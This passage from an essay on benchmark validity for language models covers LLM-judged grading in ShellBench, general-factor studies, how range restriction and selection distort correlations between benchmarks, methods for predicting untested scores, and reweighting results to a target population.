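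Most of ShellBench has no answer key. On 90 tasks, a language model grades each result against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the result must meet all of them. This allows more open-ended work than exact matching does, but the task still has to produce something the judge can check. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) lists "a verifiable answer" among the things an agent must provide. In 77 tasks, the agent is therefore asked which files it used, and the judge checks that the answer names them.

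This requirement can decide the score. In one task, agents had to choose a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, diet and travel time. They chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agents didn't name the required files. An auditor would be right to insist on sources, but someone organizing a dinner with friends probably wouldn't, and might count 98 percent of the attempts as successes instead of 29 percent.

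The leading models in ShellBench are GPT-6 Astra with 62.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4. These scores are too close for 100 tasks to show which model is best. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, and it helped select the scenarios and test the tasks. People who graded a sample of the same criteria agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. The sample deliberately mixed passes and fails, so it doesn't give the error rate for whole tasks, but one wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail a task.

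DeepSeek V4 Pro, run in Pi, passed 49.5 percent of RealReplicaBench and 21.2 percent of ShellBench. Both benchmarks began with millions of real requests, and both give credit only for complete success. The settings weren't identical, and the ShellBench score is an average over three levels of reasoning effort, but even at the highest level the model averaged only 27.1 percent. Even when benchmarks start from real requests, scores evidently depend a great deal on whose requests they are and what the designers add to them.

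Developers may also be able to train models on tasks similar to ShellBench's, a weakness it would share with more artificial tests. One of ShellBench's partners, Parsewave, has used the same method to make reinforcement-learning tasks for leading AI laboratories.

### Tasks that nobody delegates

Logs are the best evidence about present use. They can show that recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, or that people use Claude for more kinds of task than they did a few months earlier. A developer deciding which common request to improve first would learn more from a log than from O*NET. For a claim about how well a model works for its current users, the logged requests are the target population, so self-selection is not an error.

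The tasks missing from a usage log become a problem when somebody wants to know what would happen if people delegated more. A task can be missing because the model can't do it, because nobody has tried, because an employer forbids it, or because the worker can't put the necessary background into words. If the model can't do the task, wider use will disappoint, whereas if nobody has tried, the log understates what the model could already do.

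Anthropic's survey suggests that some tasks are missing from Claude's log for reasons other than AI being unable to do them. The share of their work that respondents said AI could already do on its own was systematically higher than the share of their occupation's tasks in the log. Anthropic notes that the survey reached people who use AI more than most, and that not everyone does every task in an occupation. The answers are also opinions about what AI can do, which respondents may never have tested.

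A direct test would list a worker's tasks for the week before anyone decides how to do them, then pick some at random for the model to do. This works only if workers list every task, and in one METR trial of AI tools, developers withheld some.

Records of requests to people avoid part of this problem. *ECom-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from past customer-service conversations, mainly about home and appliance products, and aims to match the mix of problems in the real business, though it uses simulated customers. A customer with a broken washing machine contacts the shop whether or not a chatbot could help, so the records include her request either way. An insurer's register of claims has the same advantage as a sampling frame, since it includes claims for flooded kitchens, which nobody would think of giving to a chatbot.

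## How selection distorts correlations between benchmarks

Benchmarks, lists of jobs and usage logs all miss some kinds of work. These gaps would matter less if models that scored well on one test also tended to score well on others, because a few tests could then represent many. Psychologists call a set of test results a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively. In the early 1900s, Charles Spearman found this pattern in schoolchildren's results in unrelated subjects and proposed that a single general factor explained it.

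Scores on two tests can correlate perfectly and still differ greatly in level, just as opinion differed between the two groups in the landline example. The apparent size of a general factor is also easy to misread because it depends on the number of tests. If each pair of m tests has correlation r, the leading dimension accounts for a share (1 + (m − 1)r)/m of the variance. With four tests, that share is 92.5 percent when r is 0.9 and still 25 percent when the tests are uncorrelated.

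### Two studies of a general factor

Writers who cite the general factor in language models say it accounts for either 85 or 66 percent of the variance, depending on which of two studies they use. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found 85 percent. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in the journal *Intelligence*, found 66 percent using 591 models and 12 tests.

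The later study is more careful. Many leaderboard entries are slight variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their initial 3,862 models. All 12 tests still correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. Tests of human ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and their general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

However, nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Three of those nine, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are hardly separate tests. Ilić and Gignac warn that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor. None of the tests covers spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. In their defence, Ilić and Gignac point out that verbal tests for people, also a narrow set, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

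### Comparing models that are nearly equal

People usually choose between models of similar ability, and correlations are lower in such groups. This effect is called range restriction.

Suppose scores on tests A and B correlate at r across all models, and measure both in standard deviations. A model's B score is then r times its A score, plus scatter with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only the models within a narrow band of A scores, so that the spread of A is k times what it was. The part of B that A predicts shrinks to a variance of r²k², but the scatter stays the same. Within the band, the correlation is

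r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.3, r′ is about 0.53.

Figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggest a realistic k. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. It lists 17 notable models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, and the spread among the top five is about 35 percent of the spread among all 17. With k = 0.35, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.59.

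A predicts B as accurately in points inside the band as outside it, even though the correlation inside is lower. If B has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, the typical error in predicting it from A is 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 9 points. That error hardly matters when two models are 50 points apart, but it makes the prediction useless when they are 5 points apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports the same pattern for shortened benchmarks, which agree with the full versions more often when the models differ more.

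Range restriction may explain a fall in correlations reported in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The average correlation between four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding was 0.90 across eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 across seven models from the following months, and 0.43 across four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, arguing that developers had all relied on larger models and more data, then branched out into reasoning models, tools and training aimed at code.

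But the formula also gives 0.43 if the spread of scores shrank to 23 percent of its earlier value and nothing else changed. Some shrinkage is likely, because the average score on a slightly larger set of five tests rose from 59 percent in the 2023–24 group to 80 percent in the next one, which left less room for models to differ.

There are too few models in these samples to settle the matter. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.9 to 0.98 for a single correlation of 0.43 from four models, and about 0.5 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90 from eight. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats advice from Perlitz and colleagues to compare benchmarks using at least ten models with a range of abilities. Even with 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero.

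With enough models, researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at the scatter instead of the correlation. Specialization should make B scores scatter more widely around the values predicted from A, whereas range restriction alone would leave the scatter unchanged. Both may be happening. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. They consider this weak evidence that the developers have different priorities.

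### Pooling old and new models

Putting models of different ages into one sample widens the range of scores and raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose older models average 30 points on each of two tests and newer ones average 80. Within each group, the standard deviation is 8 points and the two scores are unrelated. If the groups are equally large, the difference between them adds 25², or 625, to the variance of each test, and the variation within them adds 8², or 64. The pooled correlation is 625/689, or 0.91, although it is zero within each group.

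Any two abilities that improved over the same years will correlate across the models from those years. This is true even if developers had to train each ability separately, which Burnham of Epoch AI raised as a possibility.

Krakauer measured how much a shared time trend contributes to the correlations between tests by removing the trend from each test. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores on five tests. Across 19 models released over about two years, the leading dimension explained 90 percent of the variance before the adjustment and 77 percent after it. The average correlation after the adjustment was still 0.71, so the shared trend explains only part of the correlation between tests.

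Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance that size predicted. Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for scale. That seems too strong, because 0.48 is about the average correlation psychologists find between people's scores on different tests, and in Ilić and Gignac's data the correlation between parameter count and the general factor was only 0.54.

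Removing the effect of size isn't always right, either. If larger models do better at everything because scale improves some shared ability, adjusting for size also removes some of the correlation that ability produces. The adjusted correlation suits a buyer comparing two models of the same size, but the unadjusted one is more relevant to predicting what a much larger model will be able to do, provided that model is built in much the same way.

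Small pooled samples can also make results look better than they are. Ho and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict METR's time horizons. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores accounted for 97 percent of the variance, but only about ten models had both results. Ho and colleagues caution that very high correlations are much easier to get with few data points. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to test, scores accounted for a median of 62 percent of the variance. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks also consist largely of software work.

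### Choosing tests that agree

A general factor summarizes the tests a researcher chose, so its strength depends on the mix. If five coding tests correlate with one another at 0.9, and a test of dealing with angry customers correlates with each of them at 0.2, the leading dimension accounts for 78 percent of the variance in the six tests. That looks like a strong general factor, but it accounts for only 7 percent of the variance in the customer test. If the same models took three tests of each kind, with correlations of 0.9 within each kind and 0.2 between kinds, the leading dimension would account for 57 percent of the variance and a second one for 37 percent.

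Ilić's 2023 study began with 60 tests and kept the 22 on which at least 80 percent of the models scored 26 percent or more, just above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The rule is sensible, because scores from guessing don't measure ability, but it also removed the hardest tests. The removed tests would probably have correlated less with the rest, as college mathematics did among the tests that remained.

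Ilić then drew two separate sets of ten tests at random, calculated a general factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. This is good evidence that the factor doesn't depend on which of the leaderboard's tests one uses, but because both sets came from the leaderboard, the result provides no evidence about tests unlike the ones on it.

Selection can also happen one question at a time. Before their main analysis, Ilić and Gignac dropped questions that models with higher total scores were no more likely to answer correctly. Test designers do this routinely, because such a question often has a wrong answer key. But the question might instead measure an ability that isn't better in generally stronger models. Either way, removing it makes the test more reliable and the positive manifold stronger.

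Studies with different tests find weaker general factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a more varied set of 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, described the results better than one. The correlation between language modelling and reasoning was only 0.22. The study covered 29 models, all now old, and the statistical fit was poor, so the exact number of factors deserves little weight.

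Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single factor to each of two successive versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which used different sets of six benchmarks. The factor explained about 77 percent of the variance in scores on the old version and 59 percent on the new one, calculated as the average of its squared correlations with the tests. The new version includes a test of following precise formatting instructions, which correlated at only 0.59 with the factor. The models and the treatment of scores also changed, so the new tests may not account for the whole drop.

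Question format also affects correlations. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) found that scores agreed most between benchmarks from the same family or with the same format, although subjects varied widely within each family or format. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore correlate partly because both are multiple-choice. A high correlation between similar tests, such as the rank correlation of 0.85 that *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports between two reasoning benchmarks, is a poor guide to how either test relates to open-ended work.

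### Choosing models by their scores

Selecting models on their results can create a negative correlation where none existed. Suppose a company trains nine models, one for each combination of 40, 60 or 80 points on coding and 40, 60 or 80 on writing. Across all nine, the two scores are unrelated. The company releases only the models that average at least 70, which leaves three:

| | Coding | Writing |
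|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 60 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 80 |

Among these three, the correlation between coding and writing is −0.5 because a model that was mediocre at one had to be good at the other to be released. Outsiders might wrongly conclude that training a model to code harms its writing.

If the scores are positively related to begin with, the same kind of selection weakens the relation and can reverse it. When both tests have the same spread, and selection reduces the spread of their total to k times its former size, the new correlation is

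r′ = ((1 + r)k² − (1 − r)) / ((1 + r)k² + (1 − r)).

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.3, this gives a correlation of 0.26, about half the figure for selection on a single test. With the same k, an initial correlation of 0.5 becomes −0.57.

This kind of selection could also explain Krakauer's 0.43. Developers seldom release a large model that is worse than its rivals at everything, but they may well release one that leads in mathematics and lags elsewhere. Krakauer also took most scores from developers' own reports, and developers decide which results to publish. Only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five of his main tests.

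The same arithmetic affects Krakauer's strongest-looking evidence for specialization. He removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of trade-offs hidden by the general factor. But his five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests of similar spread, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/4.

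The pattern within that average can still be informative, because arithmetic doesn't determine which tests pair up. After the adjustment, the correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and expert-level science questions, 0.53 between school mathematics and coding, and −0.80 between school mathematics and the science questions. However, with 19 models from several generations, a few unusual ones could have produced these pairs, and the correlation between competition mathematics and science had nearly disappeared among the models of mid-2024.

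### What researchers can correct

Range restriction is the easiest of these distortions to correct on paper. If the spread in the full group is known, the formula works in reverse:

r = r′ / √(r′² + k²(1 − r′²)).

With k = 0.3, the formula corrects an observed correlation of 0.53 back to 0.9. But the correction also widens the confidence interval. If the 0.53 came from ten models, the interval would run from −0.15 to 0.87 before correction and from −0.45 to 0.99 after. The formula also assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter, an assumption that fails when scores approach 100 percent.

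For pooled samples, researchers can subtract the effect of date or size, as Krakauer and Kearns did, or compare models released within a few months of each other. The second approach narrows the range again, so it helps to report the typical prediction error in points along with the correlation. Researchers can also merge near-duplicate tests or give them less weight. Selection by developers is harder to undo, because outsiders rarely see unreleased models. A developer could check how much this selection matters by calculating the same correlations across all the models it has trained.

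None of these corrections can account for a type of task that is missing from the data, because the correlations among the included tests don't determine how any of them correlates with a missing one. Even knowing how one included test correlates with a new test doesn't determine how the others do. If two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the first correlates at 0.5 with a new test of negotiation, the second could correlate with the negotiation test at anything from 0.07 to 0.83.

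No such correlation is available for the loss adjuster's dispute with the builder, because nobody has scored a range of models on it. Statistical methods can fill in a model's missing score on a test only if other models have scores on that test. Scoring a dozen models of varied ability would be enough for a useful start. If their scores on real disputes correlated at 0.9 with their scores on an existing benchmark, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.97.

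## Predicting performance on task types that were not tested

Researchers can test a method for predicting benchmark scores in three ways, each harder than the last. In a hidden-score test, they hide one model's score on a benchmark that other models have taken, and use the method to predict it. In a new-benchmark test, the method has no scores from the benchmark. In a new-kind test, it also has no scores from similar benchmarks, as when someone uses results in mathematics and coding to predict how a model would handle the loss adjuster's dispute. It is easy to mistake success at predicting hidden scores for success at predicting performance on new kinds of task.

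### Recovering hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3 percent) had a score. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 90 to 99 percent then counts as much as going from 50 to about 92. Next it rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predicted value for a model on a benchmark is

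overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

A model's offset is how far its known scores lie above or below the overall average, and a benchmark's offset is defined the same way. The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe the model, and b₁ and b₂ describe the benchmark. A program alternately adjusts the models' numbers and the benchmarks' numbers until they fit the known scores well, then converts each prediction back to a percentage. In the completed table, the main dimension orders models by overall strength, much like the general factor. A second dimension separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web search.

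When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 11 for guessing each benchmark's average. Using only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), they predicted the whole table of scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure is somewhat too low, because they chose the five using the same table and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

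They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models alone. The median error was 4.8 points when five of a new model's scores were known and 2.6 when ten were, but known scores again counted as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had only 21 scores in the table, so with ten of them known, its median error of 0.5 points is close to the smallest error on the eleven scores that actually had to be predicted.

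### When the predictions fail

The median error does not show how large the biggest errors are. BenchPress's 90 percent prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60 has a range of roughly 46 to 74. Errors are larger for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models or no other benchmark that closely tracks them, and for models that are weaker or unlike any other in the table. Users can estimate the risk of a large error in advance from these signs and from how much alternative methods disagree. For the 20 percent of predictions that looked safest, the median error was only 1.8 points.

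Removing every other benchmark in the target benchmark's category made no detectable difference to how well BenchPress predicted scores. It could predict a mathematics score, for example, about as well without the other mathematics benchmarks. This is some evidence that results in different fields share a common pattern. However, other models' scores on the target benchmark stayed in the table, so this was still a hidden-score test.

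Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and popular benchmarks are over-represented in the table, and developers choose which results to publish, so the gaps are not random. A trial can hide only scores that somebody reported, so the 4.6-point error applies only to those. If a developer skips a benchmark because its model does badly on it, BenchPress will tend to predict too high a score there, and the trial won't detect the mistake. Running a random hundred of the 8,568 missing evaluations would test this directly.

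This kind of prediction is less accurate when there is less data. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same general technique to two collections of results. With half of the task scores known, and 93 models in one collection and 45 in the other, the average error was about 10 points in each. With ten models and a fifth of the scores known, it rose to 21 points in one and 14 in the other. The paper's own method reduced these larger errors to 17 and 11 points. It also uses the models' stored answers, comparing how models respond to similar questions even if no two models answered the same ones.

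BenchPress can't usefully predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been run on, so it doesn't attempt the new-benchmark test. But it needs scores from only a few models. In a trial on 23 well-covered benchmarks, its median error was 5.8 points with scores from five models and 4.7 with scores from twenty. For the loss adjuster's dispute, the obstacle is building a test that could be run on even five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say they have not tried the method in several areas, including robotics and speech.

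### Predicting from a description

Another approach is to predict a score from a written description, before anyone has built the benchmark. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers. For each result, a language model described the task, data and scoring method, leaving out the dataset's name and any scores. Other models then predicted the result from the description.

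GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025, which came after its training data ended. Always guessing the average would have given an error of 23 points. Seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on the 20 descriptions each of them tried. GPT-5 did nearly as well on datasets introduced in the paper reporting the result (15.1 points) as on established ones (14.7).

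GPT-5 can therefore predict scores on new benchmarks, but only roughly. An error of 15 points is too large for choosing between models, though designers could use the predictions to spot planned benchmarks that will probably be too easy. GPT-5 was better at ordering tasks. Given descriptions of two parts of the same dataset, it usually picked the one on which the model being evaluated had scored higher, especially when the gap was large. This compares tasks for a single model, so it doesn't help a buyer rank models. Researchers had also chosen to build and publish all the target benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about the kinds of work that researchers avoid.

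In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict success on individual items by rating what each item demands. They wrote 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the item is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

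A language model rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items and estimated the level on each scale at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands a 4 on the second scale and the model's level there is only 2. To make the actual predictions, they trained a statistical program on the ratings and on how easy each answer was to guess.

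Accuracy here is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to an item the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks withheld from its training, and 0.75 on benchmarks withheld entirely. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks and much further on withheld benchmarks. Rated demands therefore predict success on new benchmarks better than the question text does, although the drop to 0.75 is substantial.

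Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the data. Their benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain too few items that are very hard for the best models. They expect accuracy on new benchmarks to recover if the training items cover the range of demands better. That is plausible, but benchmark designers filter out some of the missing combinations. Only around 300 of the 16,108 items place any real demand on understanding other people. Someone could rate the adjuster's dispute on all 18 scales and get a prediction, but it would rest on very few comparable items.

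### Commonsense tests and what they predict

Some benchmarks are presented as measuring an ability that many other tasks require. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether this is true of four popular commonsense benchmarks, whose questions cover, for example, how an everyday scene will continue or how to use a household object. They ran 23 models from six families on the original and revised versions of these benchmarks and on eight other tasks, including recognizing sarcasm and interpreting indirect requests. They then predicted each family's results on the eight tasks using a formula fitted to the other five families.

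This is a hidden-score test, because the formula uses other models' scores on the target task. The commonsense scores clearly passed it for only two tasks. They helped account for 48 percent of the variance in accuracy on a task about false beliefs and 45 percent on one about the physical consequences of actions, while model size and three unrelated benchmarks alone accounted for almost none. They helped account for 24 percent on a task about what speakers presuppose. For sarcasm and a test of reading emotions and intentions, the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

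The benchmarks' labels gave little indication of where to expect success. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks that supposedly involved the same type of common sense than with tasks that involved a different type. Cleaning up the benchmarks didn't help either. The original WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous references, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but the correlation for a paraphrased version was only 0.35.

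Noise may explain some of the failures. The smallest task has 31 items, so a single score near 50 percent on it has a standard error of about 9 points. The models are all fairly small, and every task is multiple-choice. The contrast with BenchPress is still informative, because BenchPress works on a table in which nearly every benchmark has a close statistical neighbour, while a task such as recognizing sarcasm may have none.

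### Task length as a predictor

Task length is an attractive predictor because people can estimate it for work that no benchmark includes, but a time horizon measured in one field may not apply to another. In its July 2025 comparison of fields, METR estimated time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter, so a prediction based on the software horizon would have greatly overestimated performance there.

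Such an error makes a task's length nearly useless for predicting whether a model will succeed at it. If a model's horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, it would complete 77 percent of half-hour software tasks but only 6 percent of half-hour computer-use tasks, according to the time-horizon formula with β set to 1.

Growth rates carried over from software better than performance levels did, with computer use trailing software by about two years. Tesla's self-driving system was an exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR also had few fields with short horizons to study, so it couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. The comparison is therefore evidence against using software results to predict performance levels on new kinds of tasks, and it gives mixed support to using them to predict trends.

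Video length had little effect on how accurately models answered questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage in long videos was hiding an effect, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant footage. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

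METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, because the question stays about the same length. This resembles one explanation for the flat slopes in the MIT study. A job's price can also fail to predict performance. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs, and METR could not explain why.

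Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon study, listed further limits for METR in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and METR's fitted curve can't show how long a task the model can complete that reliably. Measuring a horizon at 99 percent reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the type that the model fails at in practice.

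Kwa also doubts that very long horizons have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean the ability to do a three-year job alone or with regular feedback from a manager, and no task in the suite distinguishes the two. Kwa still stands by the measured rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

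### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that model rankings carry over even if scores don't. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, for which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their order hardly changed, and improvements in accuracy on the old images corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. Someone who used the original scores to pick the better of two models would usually have been right, even though those scores overstated accuracy on the new images.

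Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, has extended this defence. He and Olawale Salaudeen assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in content. When they trained the best-known ImageNet designs from scratch on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt and colleagues later found that language model rankings on different benchmarks agreed much more closely when they gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it.

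This suggests that rankings disagree partly because some developers have prepared their models for a type of task and others haven't. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise mention evidence that the second dimension in their table is related to this preparation. But training all the models equally removes a difference that matters to a buyer, who must choose among models as sold. It also requires training data for the target task, which exist for image classification but hardly at all for disputes with builders.

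Without equal training, the results are mixed. In hidden-score tests, BenchPress put 92 percent of pairs of models in the right order when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. But its predicted top tenth contained only 72 percent of the models that belonged in it, and buyers mostly compare models near the top. In the study by Gevers and Daelemans, models moved by six places on average between a commonsense benchmark and another task, compared with about 7.7 places if the 23 models were shuffled at random. Rankings can change even between tasks of the same general kind, as Fable 5's did between GDPval and Mercor's extension.

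An insurer mainly needs to know how often a model would settle disputes with builders, and even a correct ranking of models would not show this. The same model could rank first with a success rate of 8 percent or 80 percent, and the insurer would consider using it only if the rate were 80 percent.

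## Reweighting and transporting results to a target population

An insurer that needs a success rate, and not only a ranking, can try to correct a benchmark score for the mix of tasks behind it. Pollsters do this routinely when a sample contains too many retired people or too few renters. An invented benchmark of 100 items shows how far the method goes:

| Type of task | Share of target population | Items in the benchmark | Success rate |
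|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable digital | 20% | 90 | 80% |
| Hard-to-check digital | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| Physical | 30% | 0 | unknown |

The model succeeds at 72 of the checkable items and 5 of the hard-to-check ones, so its raw score is 77 percent. The shares in the second column depend on how the score will be used, and the calculations below treat them as fixed.

### Weighting by task type

Leave physical work aside for now. Checkable tasks then make up 20/70 of the target population, or 28.6 percent, and hard-to-check tasks the other 71.4 percent. The importance weight of a task type is

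w = share of the target population / share of the sample.

This gives weights of 0.286/0.9 = 0.32 for checkable tasks and 0.714/0.1 = 7.14 for hard-to-check ones, so one hard-to-check task counts more than 22 times as much as a checkable one. The corrected score is the weighted mean Σ(w × y)/Σw, where w is a task's weight and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It is about 59 percent.

Post-stratification gives the same figure in fewer steps. It multiplies the average within each type by that type's share of the population and adds the results: 0.286 × 80 + 0.714 × 50 ≈ 59. A related method, Horvitz–Thompson weighting, divides each result by the task's probability of selection. Benchmark designers seldom know those probabilities, unlike survey designers, who set them.

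The correction costs a lot of precision. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

with both sums taken over all items. Here it is 100²/519, or about 19. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent, compared with 69 to 85 for the raw score, because the corrected figure depends mostly on ten items. Adding 90 more checkable items would barely change the effective sample size (19.4), while adding just ten more hard-to-check items would double it to 38.

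Reweighting works well when the sample contains plenty of every type of task. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 14,042 questions of MMLU in three ways: weighting subjects equally, weighting them by number of questions, and doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model scored 79.7, 79.6 and 77.6 percent, and the ranking of models did not change. No subject was missing, and the third scheme only doubled some weights.

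*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, and failure depended on the question's difficulty, so the new set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the paper grouped the questions by how well all the models had done on the originals, then weighted each group to match its share of the original set. Reweighting was possible here too because the original list was complete and the models had already answered every question on it.

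*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks meant to reflect real use weight each domain by how often users encounter it. In the paper's simplest mathematical case, giving every region of the task space equal weight makes a model look twice as reliable as users find it, because users encounter large gaps in its abilities more often than small ones.

All these methods need results for each type of task. Nobody can reweight a published score of 77 percent without knowing which items the model got right. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a report should preserve the detail that later claims will need, since an average can hide it.

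### Overlap and equal success within a type

The 59 percent figure depends on two assumptions. The first, called overlap, is that every task type in the target population also occurs in the sample. The second is that, within each type, the model succeeds equally often on tasks in the benchmark and tasks left out of it.

Overlap fails for physical work, which makes up 30 percent of the population, because the benchmark has no physical items to reweight. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this gap, because its formula uses only the items in the benchmark. It is still 19 if the two digital weights are calculated from the shares of all work (0.2/0.9 and 0.5/0.1).

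The assumption of equal success is harder to verify. The ten hard-to-check items are probably the easiest of their kind to check, because the designers would have left out harder ones. Difficulty filtering and training on similar tasks can also break the assumption. For example, five models scored 13 to 27 points lower on Mercor's new tasks than on GDPval's public ones. If success rates on unsampled digital tasks were that much lower in the invented example, the true rate for digital work would be 32 to 46 percent instead of 59.

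Narrower task types make it more plausible that success rates are equal on benchmark and target tasks of the same type, but less plausible that the benchmark includes every type in the target population. "Insurance work" is too broad, because a made-up claim with a table of costs is much easier than the flooded kitchen claim. "Claims in which the adjuster must find out how a pipe failed" is better, but there may be no benchmark that contains one. In Mercor's map, coverage falls from 73 percent of job families to 5 percent of individual tasks.

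The target mix may also change once people start using the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that in an open-ended conversation, a user's next request may depend on the model's earlier replies and on the interface design. A log of requests to an old model may therefore give the wrong weights for a new one.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to work out from stated assumptions whether a result can be carried from one setting to another, which they call transportability. In their opening example, researchers have run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, they can take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by New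 York's ages:

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers aged z).

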